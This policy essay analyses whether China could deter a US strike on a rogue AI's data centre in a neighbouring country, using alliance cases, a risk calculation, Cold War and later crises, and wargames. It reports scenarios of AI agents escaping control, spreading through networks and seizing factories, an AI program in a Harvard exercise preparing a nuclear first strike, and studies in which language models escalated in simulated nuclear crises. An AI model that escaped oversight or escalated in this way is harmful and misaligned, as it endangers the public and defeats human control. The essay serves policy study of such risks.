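North Korea is the only one of China's neighbours that is also its treaty ally. The treaty makes China's warning against a strike there more believable and may deter Washington altogether. If Washington struck anyway, Beijing would find it harder to limit itself to a protest. North Korea also has nuclear weapons and might use them before Beijing had decided how to respond. On the other hand, China may have more influence in Pyongyang than anyone else, so Chinese engineers would have a better chance of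 getting into the building.

If the data centre were in a country without an alliance, such as Laos or Mongolia, China could choose its response freely, and the host government would be freer to accept help from both sides. American leaders would find it easier to convince themselves that China was bluffing than in the other two versions. They might be right, but Chinese leaders who had made a public promise could feel bound by it even without a treaty. An American president is probably most likely to order the strike in this version.

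**A Chinese strike on a US ally.** In this case, the rogue AI is running in Japan and China fires a conventional missile at it. American troops live nearby, and a treaty binds the United States to respond. US missile-warning crews would have to judge within minutes whether the missile was heading for a data centre or an American base. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) explains that their system exists mainly to detect nuclear attack on the United States. If the missile were a DF-26, the crews couldn't be sure that its warhead was conventional.

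The CSIS wargames resemble this third version. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a country whose ally had suffered a limited missile attack. The attack killed about 20 of the ally's personnel and four military advisers from the players' country. The players expected limited conventional retaliation for their countermeasures, but the rival attacked much more widely, hitting early-warning radars and satellites. All the players then considered the two countries to be at war, but they kept their responses below the nuclear threshold. Players who did not know how much the rival relied on AI chose heavier attacks than those who did.

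A strike on a neighbour would be most likely to grow into a major war if China struck Japan, because that could kill Americans within the first hour. Chinese leaders presumably know this, which makes them less likely to order such a strike.

### Does it matter whether the weapon is nuclear?

Conventional and nuclear attacks may look alike before impact, but a conventional strike leaves intact the "firebreak", the boundary between conventional and nuclear war. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Sugden, 2021) examines how great powers might attack each other's homelands with conventional weapons, and how each views the other's firebreak. If Chinese and American leaders put the firebreak in different places, one side could cross the other's without realizing it.

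An American nuclear strike would remove much of the uncertainty because it would cross everyone's threshold for escalation. China would have to consider whether the next one would hit its own territory. Its leaders might decide that a conventional response would look weak, even if they had planned one.

In a conventional attack, aircraft may have to destroy air defences before they can reach the data centre, and they may have to return the following night, which gives Chinese officers more to misread than a single missile would. A conventional strike is also easier to order. The National Research Council committee discussed the worry that presidents might be tempted to use a fast conventional weapon, and replied that careful procedures were a better remedy than going without the weapon. That is reasonable for an ordinary target, but a president who has been told that an AI will escape by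 morning may be unwilling to take the time for such procedures.

A conventional strike is therefore less likely than a nuclear one to cause a war, but a president is more likely to order it. For a president who has already decided to attack, conventional weapons are the better choice, because a nuclear weapon would raise the chance of war far more than the chance of stopping the AI.

### A calculation that explains the disagreement

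This illustration uses invented numbers. Let *r* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody strikes, *p* the chance that a strike prevents the catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the strike starts a great-power war. Assume that catastrophe and war are equally bad, and ignore the strike's direct damage.

Waiting carries a risk of *r*. Striking carries the remaining AI risk, *r* × (1 − *p*), plus the risk of war, *q*. Striking is therefore better only when:

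*q* < *r* × *p*

Suppose American officials put *r* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.3. They should then accept a strike only if the chance of war is below 6 percent. If Chinese officials agree about *p* but put *r* at 0.02, their limit is 0.6 percent.

Now suppose both governments expect a strike to carry a 3 percent chance of war. By the American estimate, striking reduces the total risk from 20 percent to 17 percent. By the Chinese estimate, it raises the total risk from 2 percent to 4.4 percent. Both governments have calculated correctly from their own estimates, but each thinks the other is risking its survival.

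Beijing publicly acknowledges that AI could be dangerous. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, warning of "technological runaway" and saying that the world of *The Terminator* could one day come true. But he was criticizing the American military's use of AI and the use of AI against other countries' sovereignty. Officials who share his view might fear AI as much as the Americans do and still oppose an American strike meant to remove the danger.

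Geography would widen the disagreement. If *d* is the direct damage from the strike as a share of the damage from a catastrophe, the condition becomes *q* < *r* × *p* − *d*. If fallout did China 2 percent as much damage as a catastrophe would, the right side of the condition for China would be 0.6 percent minus 2 percent, or −1.4 percent. Beijing would then oppose the strike even if it were certain that no war would follow.

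Both governments would also have reasons to misstate *q*. China partly controls the likelihood of war because it chooses whether to retaliate. It benefits if the risk looks high, whereas Americans who favour a strike would want to play it down. An intelligence estimate of 3 percent would therefore depend partly on a guess about whether China was bluffing.

The most serious fault in the calculation is that it compares striking only with doing nothing. Governments could instead cut the power, search for copies together or send engineers. Let *a* be the chance that such peaceful measures prevent the catastrophe, and assume they carry no risk of war. Striking is then better only when *q* < *r* × (*p* − *a*). With the American figures and *a* at 0.2, the limit on *q* drops from 6 percent to 2 percent. If *a* is 0.3 or more, no chance of war is low enough to justify the strike.

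Beijing could raise *a* by offering engineers and access to records, which would weaken the case for a strike even among Americans who were terrified of the AI. If built before a crisis, the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend could lower *r* by limiting the damage a rogue AI could do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of game models to study the AI race and finds that shared dangers, such as AI that its makers can't control, could create conditions for cooperation.

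The model also treats a war and an AI catastrophe as equally bad, although a limited naval war would be far less terrible than human extinction. If war were only a quarter as bad, the American limit would rise to 24 percent. It also treats the two dangers as separate, but a war would make the AI harder to stop by ending any joint search for copies of it. Finally, the model leaves out that a strike is irreversible, and that waiting a day first may reveal whether the AI has already escaped from the building.

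### Would two nuclear powers stop short of war?

There is a good case that the United States and China would avoid war after such a strike. Neither government would want to lose its cities over a data centre in a third country. If the strike destroyed the AI, the reason for the confrontation would be gone. Washington could claim success for removing the danger, and Beijing for forcing an apology or compensation.

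In 2015, Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, put the odds of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China "somewhere between nil and zero". He defended this view in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), a reply to an essay in which Talmadge (2018) argued that the odds were higher than most policymakers thought. Blair believes the nuclear threshold between the two countries is very high, and he objects that Talmadge expects the United States to begin any war with a full-scale air and missile assault.

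His objection is somewhat persuasive in the hypothetical case, because the United States would be targeting one building outside China. Chinese nuclear forces would not be in danger at first, and both governments would have several chances to stop before those forces were threatened.

But a high nuclear threshold does not rule out a conventional war. It could even encourage one, if leaders felt free to sink ships because they were sure nobody would use nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense thinks that China, despite its no-first-use pledge, increasingly wants its nuclear forces to deter outsiders from joining a conventional conflict, and that this raises the risk of unintended escalation. If Beijing hinted at nuclear use to keep the Americans out, Washington would have to guess whether the threshold was as high as Blair believes.

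Fear of the AI could make Beijing's warning less effective before a strike, and it could also weaken restraint afterwards. If a copy of the AI survived the first strike, an American president might accept Chinese retaliation and strike again.

The experimental evidence can't settle the matter. The organizers of the CSIS wargames scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did. The games show that experienced people prefer to avoid nuclear war, but not whether a real opponent would have compromised with them. Theories of accidental escalation are no better tested, since no nuclear war has ever started. Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues brought Russian and Chinese researchers into the debate about these theories in *Entanglement*, and observed that it had been almost entirely American for years.

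The two countries would probably stop after one conventional strike that Washington had announced to Beijing beforehand and killed no Chinese citizens. They might not stop after a nuclear explosion near the Chinese border or a week of bombing. They would be much less likely to stop once American forces began hitting missile units on the Chinese mainland, so a president considering even a small strike should decide in advance whether to leave those units alone if the United States loses a ship.

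## What do earlier crises over third countries show?

Earlier crises suggest that two rivals who fear the same danger in a third country may cooperate on treaties, sanctions and public statements, but not on an attack. In 1963–64 and 1969, the rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union, and the third country was China, which was developing nuclear weapons. In 2017 the danger was North Korea's missiles, and in 2022 it was a possible Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine. None of the strikes officials proposed or feared took place, so nobody knows how the other side would have responded to one.

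### 1963–64: Washington seeks Soviet help against China's bomb

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear-armed China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless Beijing gave up its programme. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to trace what followed. They found that the Pentagon had planned air strikes and the CIA had studied a commando raid, though Bundy later insisted that it had all been talk. One official recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese sites. Historians still disagree about how serious Kennedy was about attacking.

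In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda to a blockade, air strikes and the use of a small nuclear weapon. The Chiefs advised against open force, because China might retaliate and might not keep any promise it made under pressure. They thought Soviet support for the pressure would make China more likely to give in. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), a collection of the documents, Burr and Richelson note that the Chiefs overestimated Moscow's influence in Beijing because they had not grasped how badly the two communist governments had fallen out.

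American officials then sounded out Moscow. In May, Bundy asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for a private discussion about China. Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a say in a NATO nuclear force. At a White House meeting in June, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said that the two superpowers could handle China together "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Another official recorded the remark in a diary, and Unredacted (2014) recounts how censors removed it from the published version.

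In July, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev and his foreign minister had repeatedly brushed aside even general discussion of the spread of nuclear weapons.

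Khrushchev had good reasons to refuse. If news had leaked that he had talked with the Americans about acting against a fellow communist country, he would have lost standing among communists everywhere. He was also less frightened of a Chinese bomb than Kennedy was. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without nuclear weapons "shouted the loudest".

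Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, analysed the refusal that September in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963). He thought that Soviet leaders expected China to need years to build weapons it could deliver, and that they hoped Mao's successors would be friendlier. They had withdrawn their specialists from China in 1960 and stopped nearly all military aid. Hughes expected them to consider force only if China became so warlike, and its weapons so advanced, that it threatened the Soviet Union.

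The superpowers did cooperate on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they and Britain signed in August 1963. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted it mainly because of his quarrel with China, which refused to sign. The treaty embarrassed Beijing but, as Hughes acknowledged, did nothing to slow its nuclear programme.

Washington also looked for another partner. In September 1963, General Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, suggested that the United States fly Taiwanese commandos to the Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a plant as remote as Baotou without being shot down. By mid-December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air strikes. The plan required a great many flights, which is probably why the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

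Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a study of these options in April 1964. He warned that American intelligence might not have found every site and that an attack would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years, after which China could rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and Beijing or Moscow could mistake a limited strike for the start of a major attack. Johnson had already concluded that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious because American weapons could reach China but China's could not reach the United States. He therefore judged the danger too small to justify the political and military risks of an attack.

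On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than attack it without provocation. The advisers still wanted to approach Moscow again, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, showed no more interest than before. Burr and Richelson think Johnson was probably influenced by the November election and by his efforts to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China, though they can't say how much the election mattered. China exploded its first bomb on October 16.

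Before the test, American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and believed that the plant at Baotou contained the reactor making the plutonium. The test showed that the bomb used enriched uranium, which China was producing at Lanzhou, in a plant that Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant running. Officials planning a strike on a rogue AI could make the same mistake and destroy the wrong data centre.

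China's nuclear programme is a better comparison for an AI project that a rival controls than for a rogue AI. Washington could accept China's bomb because it expected to deter China from using it, but no government could count on deterring a rogue AI. American officials also had nearly two years to debate the Chinese programme, and Robert Johnson's long studies changed that debate. If an AI were expected to spread within days, nobody would have time to write such studies.

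### 1969: Moscow asks Washington about a strike

In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in the river between their countries. The Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the border over the previous three years. American commanders in the Pacific thought the buildup might be a precaution against China or preparation for a pre-emptive strike on its nuclear sites, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000).

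That August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. He may have wanted an answer, or he may have expected the Americans to repeat the question to others, who would take it as a threat.

On August 27 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out others about such an attack. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), a study for the American research organization CNA, argues that Beijing had dismissed earlier Soviet hints of a nuclear attack but began to take them seriously that summer. Helms had made the Soviet threat more believable, whether or not he intended to. The Chinese and Soviet premiers met at Beijing's airport on September 11, and border talks opened in October.

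No published American document records a threat by President Nixon to answer a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. A popular story nevertheless credits him with preventing the attack by making such a threat. The story spread in 2010, when *The Telegraph* reported a Chinese historian's claim that Washington had threatened 130 Soviet cities. A reader told National Review that the story seemed to have some merit and cited the record of Davydov's question, but that record supports only the claim that Moscow asked about an attack.

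Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert in October 1969, but it is weak evidence for the story. William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball, whose book on the alert the National Security Archive summarizes, connect it to Vietnam. Nixon wanted North Vietnam and its Soviet backers to think he might be "crazy" enough to go much further in that war. The dates also fit poorly, because the alert began on October 13, after Beijing had publicly agreed to the border talks.

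American officials did oppose a Soviet attack, but more mildly than in the popular story. According to Henry Kissinger's memoirs, Nixon told his advisers in August that letting the Soviet Union "smash" China would be against American interests. In a speech on September 5, Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson said that the United States would not exploit the quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a major war. The author Patrick Tyler has argued almost the opposite of the popular story, that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike. The available evidence best supports the view that the United States expressed concern publicly but did not threaten force.

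It is also unclear whether Moscow meant to attack. Whether its threats succeeded depends on its aim, since they brought China to the negotiating table but did not stop the nuclear programme. China carried out its first underground nuclear test on September 22, and Kissinger told Nixon that it was a sign of technical progress, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Fear of the Soviet Union also gave Beijing a reason to improve relations with Washington, and Nixon visited China in 1972.

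Moscow threatened China while their 1950 alliance treaty was still formally in force, although Hughes had predicted that Moscow would renounce the alliance and side openly with the United States before using force. A treaty may therefore be a poor guide to how allies will behave in a crisis.

Nobody could count on threats like those of 1969 to work against a rogue AI, but Davydov's question is relevant to an AI emergency. If American diplomats privately asked Beijing how it would react to a strike on a neighbour of China, and the question leaked, the neighbour's government would take it as a threat. Chinese leaders who had been willing to discuss the problem quietly might then feel they had to condemn the idea in public.

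### 2017: Threatening North Korea while reassuring China

North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017. In August, President Trump threatened the country with "fire and fury", and the North Korean army said it was completing plans to fire missiles near the American island of Guam. China also opposed North Korea's nuclear programme. But it had long worried that a war would send refugees into its northeast and leave a united Korea allied with the United States on its border, according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'should stay neutral if North Korea attacks US'*.

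On August 11 the *Global Times*, a state-owned Chinese newspaper, suggested that China should stay neutral if North Korea first launched missiles that threatened American soil and the United States retaliated. But it said China should prevent the United States and South Korea from carrying out strikes and trying to overthrow the North Korean government. This position roughly matches China's duty under the 1961 treaty.

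Experts disagreed about how much weight to give the editorial. The newspaper belongs to the group that publishes the Communist Party's official daily, and Morris (2017), in *Editorial Signals China Won't Back North Korean Aggression*, reported that some outsiders took the editorial as a message from China's leaders. A Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, *China should be neutral if North Korea fires first on U.S*, said the paper is widely read but does not represent government policy. The Chinese Foreign Ministry made no such promise or threat. It urged both countries to "stop provoking each other", according to DW's *Nations start to choose sides in event of North Korea war*. This arrangement may have been useful to Chinese leaders because they could still disown a warning that Washington might take seriously.

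The editorial did not say what China should do if the United States struck first but attacked only missile or nuclear sites and left the government in place. That possibility is the closest to the AI case. An American president planning a strike on one data centre would need to know how China would respond, and could not safely infer that from a newspaper.

Washington tried to reassure Beijing about its aims. In August, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson and Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States did not seek to overthrow the North Korean government or to station troops north of the line dividing Korea. In December, Tillerson said at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that American and Chinese officials had discussed how to secure North Korea's nuclear weapons if the country became unstable. He said the United States had assured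 China that any American troops who had to go north would return south afterwards.

This assurance addressed one of China's main fears, but Beijing had reasons to doubt it. In October, Trump had publicly told Tillerson that he was wasting his time trying to negotiate with North Korea, and he dismissed Tillerson the following March. The troops' withdrawal would also have depended on when Washington considered the weapons secure, and American officers might have spent months searching for them.

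The two countries did act together at the United Nations. China voted for three rounds of Security Council sanctions between August and December 2017, including limits on North Korea's fuel imports. The immediate crisis eased in 2018, when Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

A similar assurance might be easier to keep in an AI emergency if a small team could shut down a data centre and leave within a day. It would be much harder to keep if the AI had spread and the team had to search the whole country. Sanctions would do little if the host government already wanted to stop the AI.

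### 2022: Warnings about nuclear use in Ukraine

By September 2022, Russian forces were retreating in parts of Ukraine, and American officials feared President Vladimir Putin might use a nuclear weapon there. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, just as China would have none to defend most of its neighbours. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned publicly that nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia and said Washington had explained privately what these would be. The Biden administration did not publish the details of its warning, but in 2024 the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told the *Guardian* that the Americans had threatened to hit Russian targets in Ukraine with conventional weapons.

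On November 4, when the German chancellor visited Beijing, Xi called on other countries to oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Ten days later, according to the White House, Xi and Biden both said they opposed nuclear use or threats in Ukraine. This was a clear public position from Russia's most important partner, although Xi had not criticized Russia by name in Beijing and China continued to trade with it.

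American officials have credited China with some influence. That December, CIA director William Burns said concerns raised by Xi and India's prime minister were having an effect on the Russians. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that he had reason to believe China had told Russia, "Don't go there." Neither man published evidence, and both served in an administration that had sought China's help.

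Xi's public statement probably did not change Putin's mind, because Putin had already said on October 27 that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine made no political or military sense. Chinese officials may have warned Moscow privately before then. But the American threats or doubts about what a nuclear weapon would achieve on the battlefield may equally have restrained Putin, or he may never have intended to use one.

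China's influence also had limits. In March 2023, Xi and Putin signed a statement that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad. Four days later, Putin announced that Russia would station some in Belarus.

In 2022 China opposed a nuclear attack that a partner might launch in a war China had not joined. If the United States considered using nuclear weapons in an AI emergency, China could object in almost the same words, and the United States would struggle to explain why it had welcomed them in 2022. Neither crisis offers a precedent for using a nuclear weapon to remove a danger that both governments fear.

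### When did the rivals act together?

In all four crises, the rivals acted together only when neither had to accept the other's use of force. They gave up relatively little by agreeing to the test ban treaty, the sanctions on North Korea and the statements about Ukraine, and none of these removed the danger. Cutting power to a data centre with the host government's consent would be a similarly modest step, but it could do more because it might stop an AI that had not yet spread.

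Joint action also requires both governments to be frightened at the same time. Kennedy wanted to act against China's nuclear programme in 1963, when Khrushchev still considered the danger distant. By 1969, when Moscow was asking about an attack on the programme, Nixon had begun to see a strong China as useful. In an AI emergency, cooperation might fail if one government became frightened even a few days after the other, so sharing evidence early could matter more than agreeing on a plan.

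A government may also want something in return for its help. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the multilateral force to win Soviet cooperation, but his secretary of state objected that the allies were too deeply involved. Even that concession might not have been enough for Khrushchev. Beijing could likewise ask for an end to American restrictions on chip exports before helping against a rogue AI. A president who had not considered that demand beforehand might lose several days arguing about it with the cabinet.

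Washington came to tolerate China's bomb, but that does not show that a country would tolerate a rival's strike. The *Global Times* editorial is the only public Chinese description of conditions for tolerating one. Its reasoning suggests that Beijing might stay out if the AI had already attacked the United States and the American response left the host government in power. This is a hopeful inference from an unofficial editorial about a different danger, and it offers little support for a preventive attack.

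Opposition was strongest when a strike threatened to leave one rival in a much stronger position than the other. Nixon did not want the Soviet Union to dominate China, and China did not want American troops on its border. Chinese leaders would have the same fear about an American strike on a neighbour, even if they believed everything Washington said about the AI. American officials could reduce that fear by keeping ground forces out or by letting Chinese engineers inspect the site afterwards.

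These cases may make preventive attacks look rarer than they are. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. China and Russia condemned the attack on Iran but did not fight for it. An American president could take this as evidence that China would also only protest an attack on a data centre, but none of these countries borders China's heartland or had a Chinese promise to defend it. In the invented case, Chinese leaders would have made that promise publicly before the attack.

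## How have players behaved in exercises about an AI crisis?

Americans playing senior officials in an AI crisis have wanted to confront China when they suspected it of an attack, and to work with China when they blamed a rogue AI. They also found that they lacked many of the tools, plans and contacts they needed. In games about a race for advanced AI, the losing side has repeatedly attacked the side that was ahead. Players made these choices in a few hours with nothing at stake, so the exercises are better evidence of gaps in a government's preparations than of what a president would do.

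### RAND's Robot Insurgency

The exercise closest to the invented case is Robot Insurgency, which is about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four two-hour runs that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee, in which the heads of the main American national security departments agree on advice for the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

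RAND's breakdown of the players adds up to 50: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs. Everyone in the fourth was a current or former official, while the third had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Because Smith and colleagues combine the results, readers can't tell whether experienced officials chose differently from junior analysts.

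At the first meeting, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment described similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

All four groups discussed who was responsible for the attack, because the answer determined what to do about China. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

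The players saw that they couldn't do all of this at once. A government can hardly send forces towards Taiwan and ask Beijing for close cooperation on network security in the same week. They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

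Players said that if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards more aggressive responses and accept disruptive preventive measures. Officials in a real crisis would probably feel the same pressure to act quickly while also being unsure who was responsible, which is a reason to wait.

In the second meeting, set a week later in the scenario, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate. All four groups said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wished Washington had already set up a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency.

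The players' change of attitude towards China is encouraging, but the exercise made it easy. Nobody played the Chinese government, so nobody could refuse the American request for help, demand something in return or accuse Washington of inventing the rogue AI. The players also received a confirmed attribution after one week, less time than OpenAI took to identify its own agents in the Hugging Face case. In a real crisis, warships might already be on their way to Taiwan by the second meeting, and Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the request was sincere.

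The players still did not trust China after they learned the cause. They worried that China or another state might take advantage of the emergency, and they wanted ways to deter this while the United States was busy with the AI. China could easily mistake such measures for preparations against it, so they might undermine the cooperation the United States was asking for.

The AI in Robot Insurgency had already spread around the world, so the players never had to decide whether to bomb a single site in another country. Their choices are therefore little evidence of how Americans would respond to a Chinese warning against such a strike.

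### What the players lacked

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those. Washington would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles, since an AI that controlled a machine might disable a software switch. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

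The players had the same trouble with infrastructure. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable parts before the AI reached them, but their best guide was the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too general for choosing what to disconnect. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care in case they couldn't recover the main systems.

The players had nobody who could quickly examine a captured copy of the AI and tell them who had made it or whether the attack was an accident. Much of that expertise is in private companies, so some players proposed a standing arrangement with AI developers. That might work well if the developer was another victim of the attack, but it would be more awkward if the company helping to identify the AI had also lost control of it.

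When the players discussed attacking the AI, their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues don't say whether any of the players meant nuclear weapons. One of them, Michael Vermeer, has separately described the obstacles to using a nuclear pulse. Still, the players raised pulse weapons in a meeting of only two hours, which suggests that officials with no practical way to fight an AI may start considering drastic ones.

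One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the US government might be unable to coordinate anything without secure equipment. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and disagreed. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

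Most of these gaps are domestic. Congress could pay for backup systems and AI analysts without any agreement with China, and both would also help in an ordinary cyberattack.

### When the losing side attacks

The players in Robot Insurgency had a common enemy, but players have been more combative when the danger was a rival's AI project that worked as intended. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another RAND exercise. In the scenario, as RAND's Rich Girven explains, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims that it already has it. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

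In Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, some players represent the American and Chinese governments and others represent technology companies. They choose their moves at the same time and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were held at conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 had between 4 and 20 players, usually 8 to 12.

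In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacks included cyber operations and military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. MAIM predicts roughly this kind of sabotage, but the prospect of it had not persuaded the leader to stop. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the losing side felt justified because it saw the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. The researchers came to believe that a credible agreement to leave both systems of government alone was critical to avoiding an attack.

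Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare and fragile. After teams signed one, a facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Rushed negotiations near the end of a game mostly failed. Teams did best when they recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many players knew a good deal about AI risk.

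The rules may explain part of this behaviour. A team that has victory conditions and knows the game will end soon has little reason to protect its reputation, whereas real governments must keep dealing with each other. Most of the games took place in Britain, the United States or online, and none of the listed locations is in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, but this mostly reflects what Western players imagine.

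Three of them also helped design the game and ran the sessions, so they influenced the stories they later analysed, a bias they acknowledge. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and much of the rest depends on memory and on reports to clients. Their account is good evidence that a race can tempt the losing side to attack, but not of how often this would happen.

### A near-launch that stayed secret

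A crisis can also begin before anyone knows whether the danger is a rogue AI or a rival state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise held in Washington on April 8, 2025. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and then indications that China might have developed AGI. Participants represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments, including China's.

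The institute did not publish how many people played or what they decided. It lists the questions they struggled with, including how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The players in Robot Insurgency also wanted a plan, but they were more hopeful about preparing one in advance.

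Red Horizon is a Harvard negotiation exercise for up to 70 people, divided into American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes the 2018 exercise, in which a software crash gave an AI program control of the American team's simulated forces. The program's goal was to win, and it prepared a nuclear first strike on Russia and China. When the screen came back on, the American players saw missile paths and a countdown that began at 50 seconds.

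The players asked how to shut the program down, whether the Russians and Chinese could see what was happening, and how to signal that it was a mistake. A computer specialist cancelled the launches by hand. Will Weinfield, one of the players, recalled that about five seconds remained.

The other teams carried on chatting as though nothing had happened, and the American players were surprised that the incident remained their secret until the final debriefing. They had less than a minute and no prepared way to explain the error. The episode is better evidence of that practical problem than of how officials would behave after such an accident. It is weak evidence that they would cover one up, because the essay does not describe a decision to hide the incident.

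In a real emergency, American submarines surfacing around the world would be hard to hide, and Chinese leaders might have to guess why they had surfaced. If Chinese leaders noticed nothing, an American president would still have reasons to stay silent, because admitting the accident would expose a weakness in the country's nuclear forces. But China would then not learn about a fault that its own systems might share.

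### Would AI advisers make a crisis worse?

Officials in an AI emergency might ask other AI models for advice, and the evidence on what advice they would get is mixed. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with OpenAI models imitating such teams in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The people and models behaved similarly on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive, and they barely changed their choices when told that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the results may not apply to current models.

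In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed rivals, in 21 games with 329 turns. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. One model that had seemed passive became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it was about to lose at the deadline. The effect of deadlines is worrying because officials in an AI emergency may believe they have only hours before the rogue AI escapes.

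Other simulations have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson were surprised that AI players running two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war. In a Taiwan exercise described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), human players escalated while the AI team tried to limit the confrontation. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that the King's College London experiments offer limited insight into real escalation because they use abstract scenarios. He supplied a model with military doctrine and historical cases, and found that when nuclear weapons appeared, their use was usually limited.

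The scenario and instructions may therefore matter as much as the model. A president could not assume that an AI adviser that was cautious in an earlier test would be cautious again.

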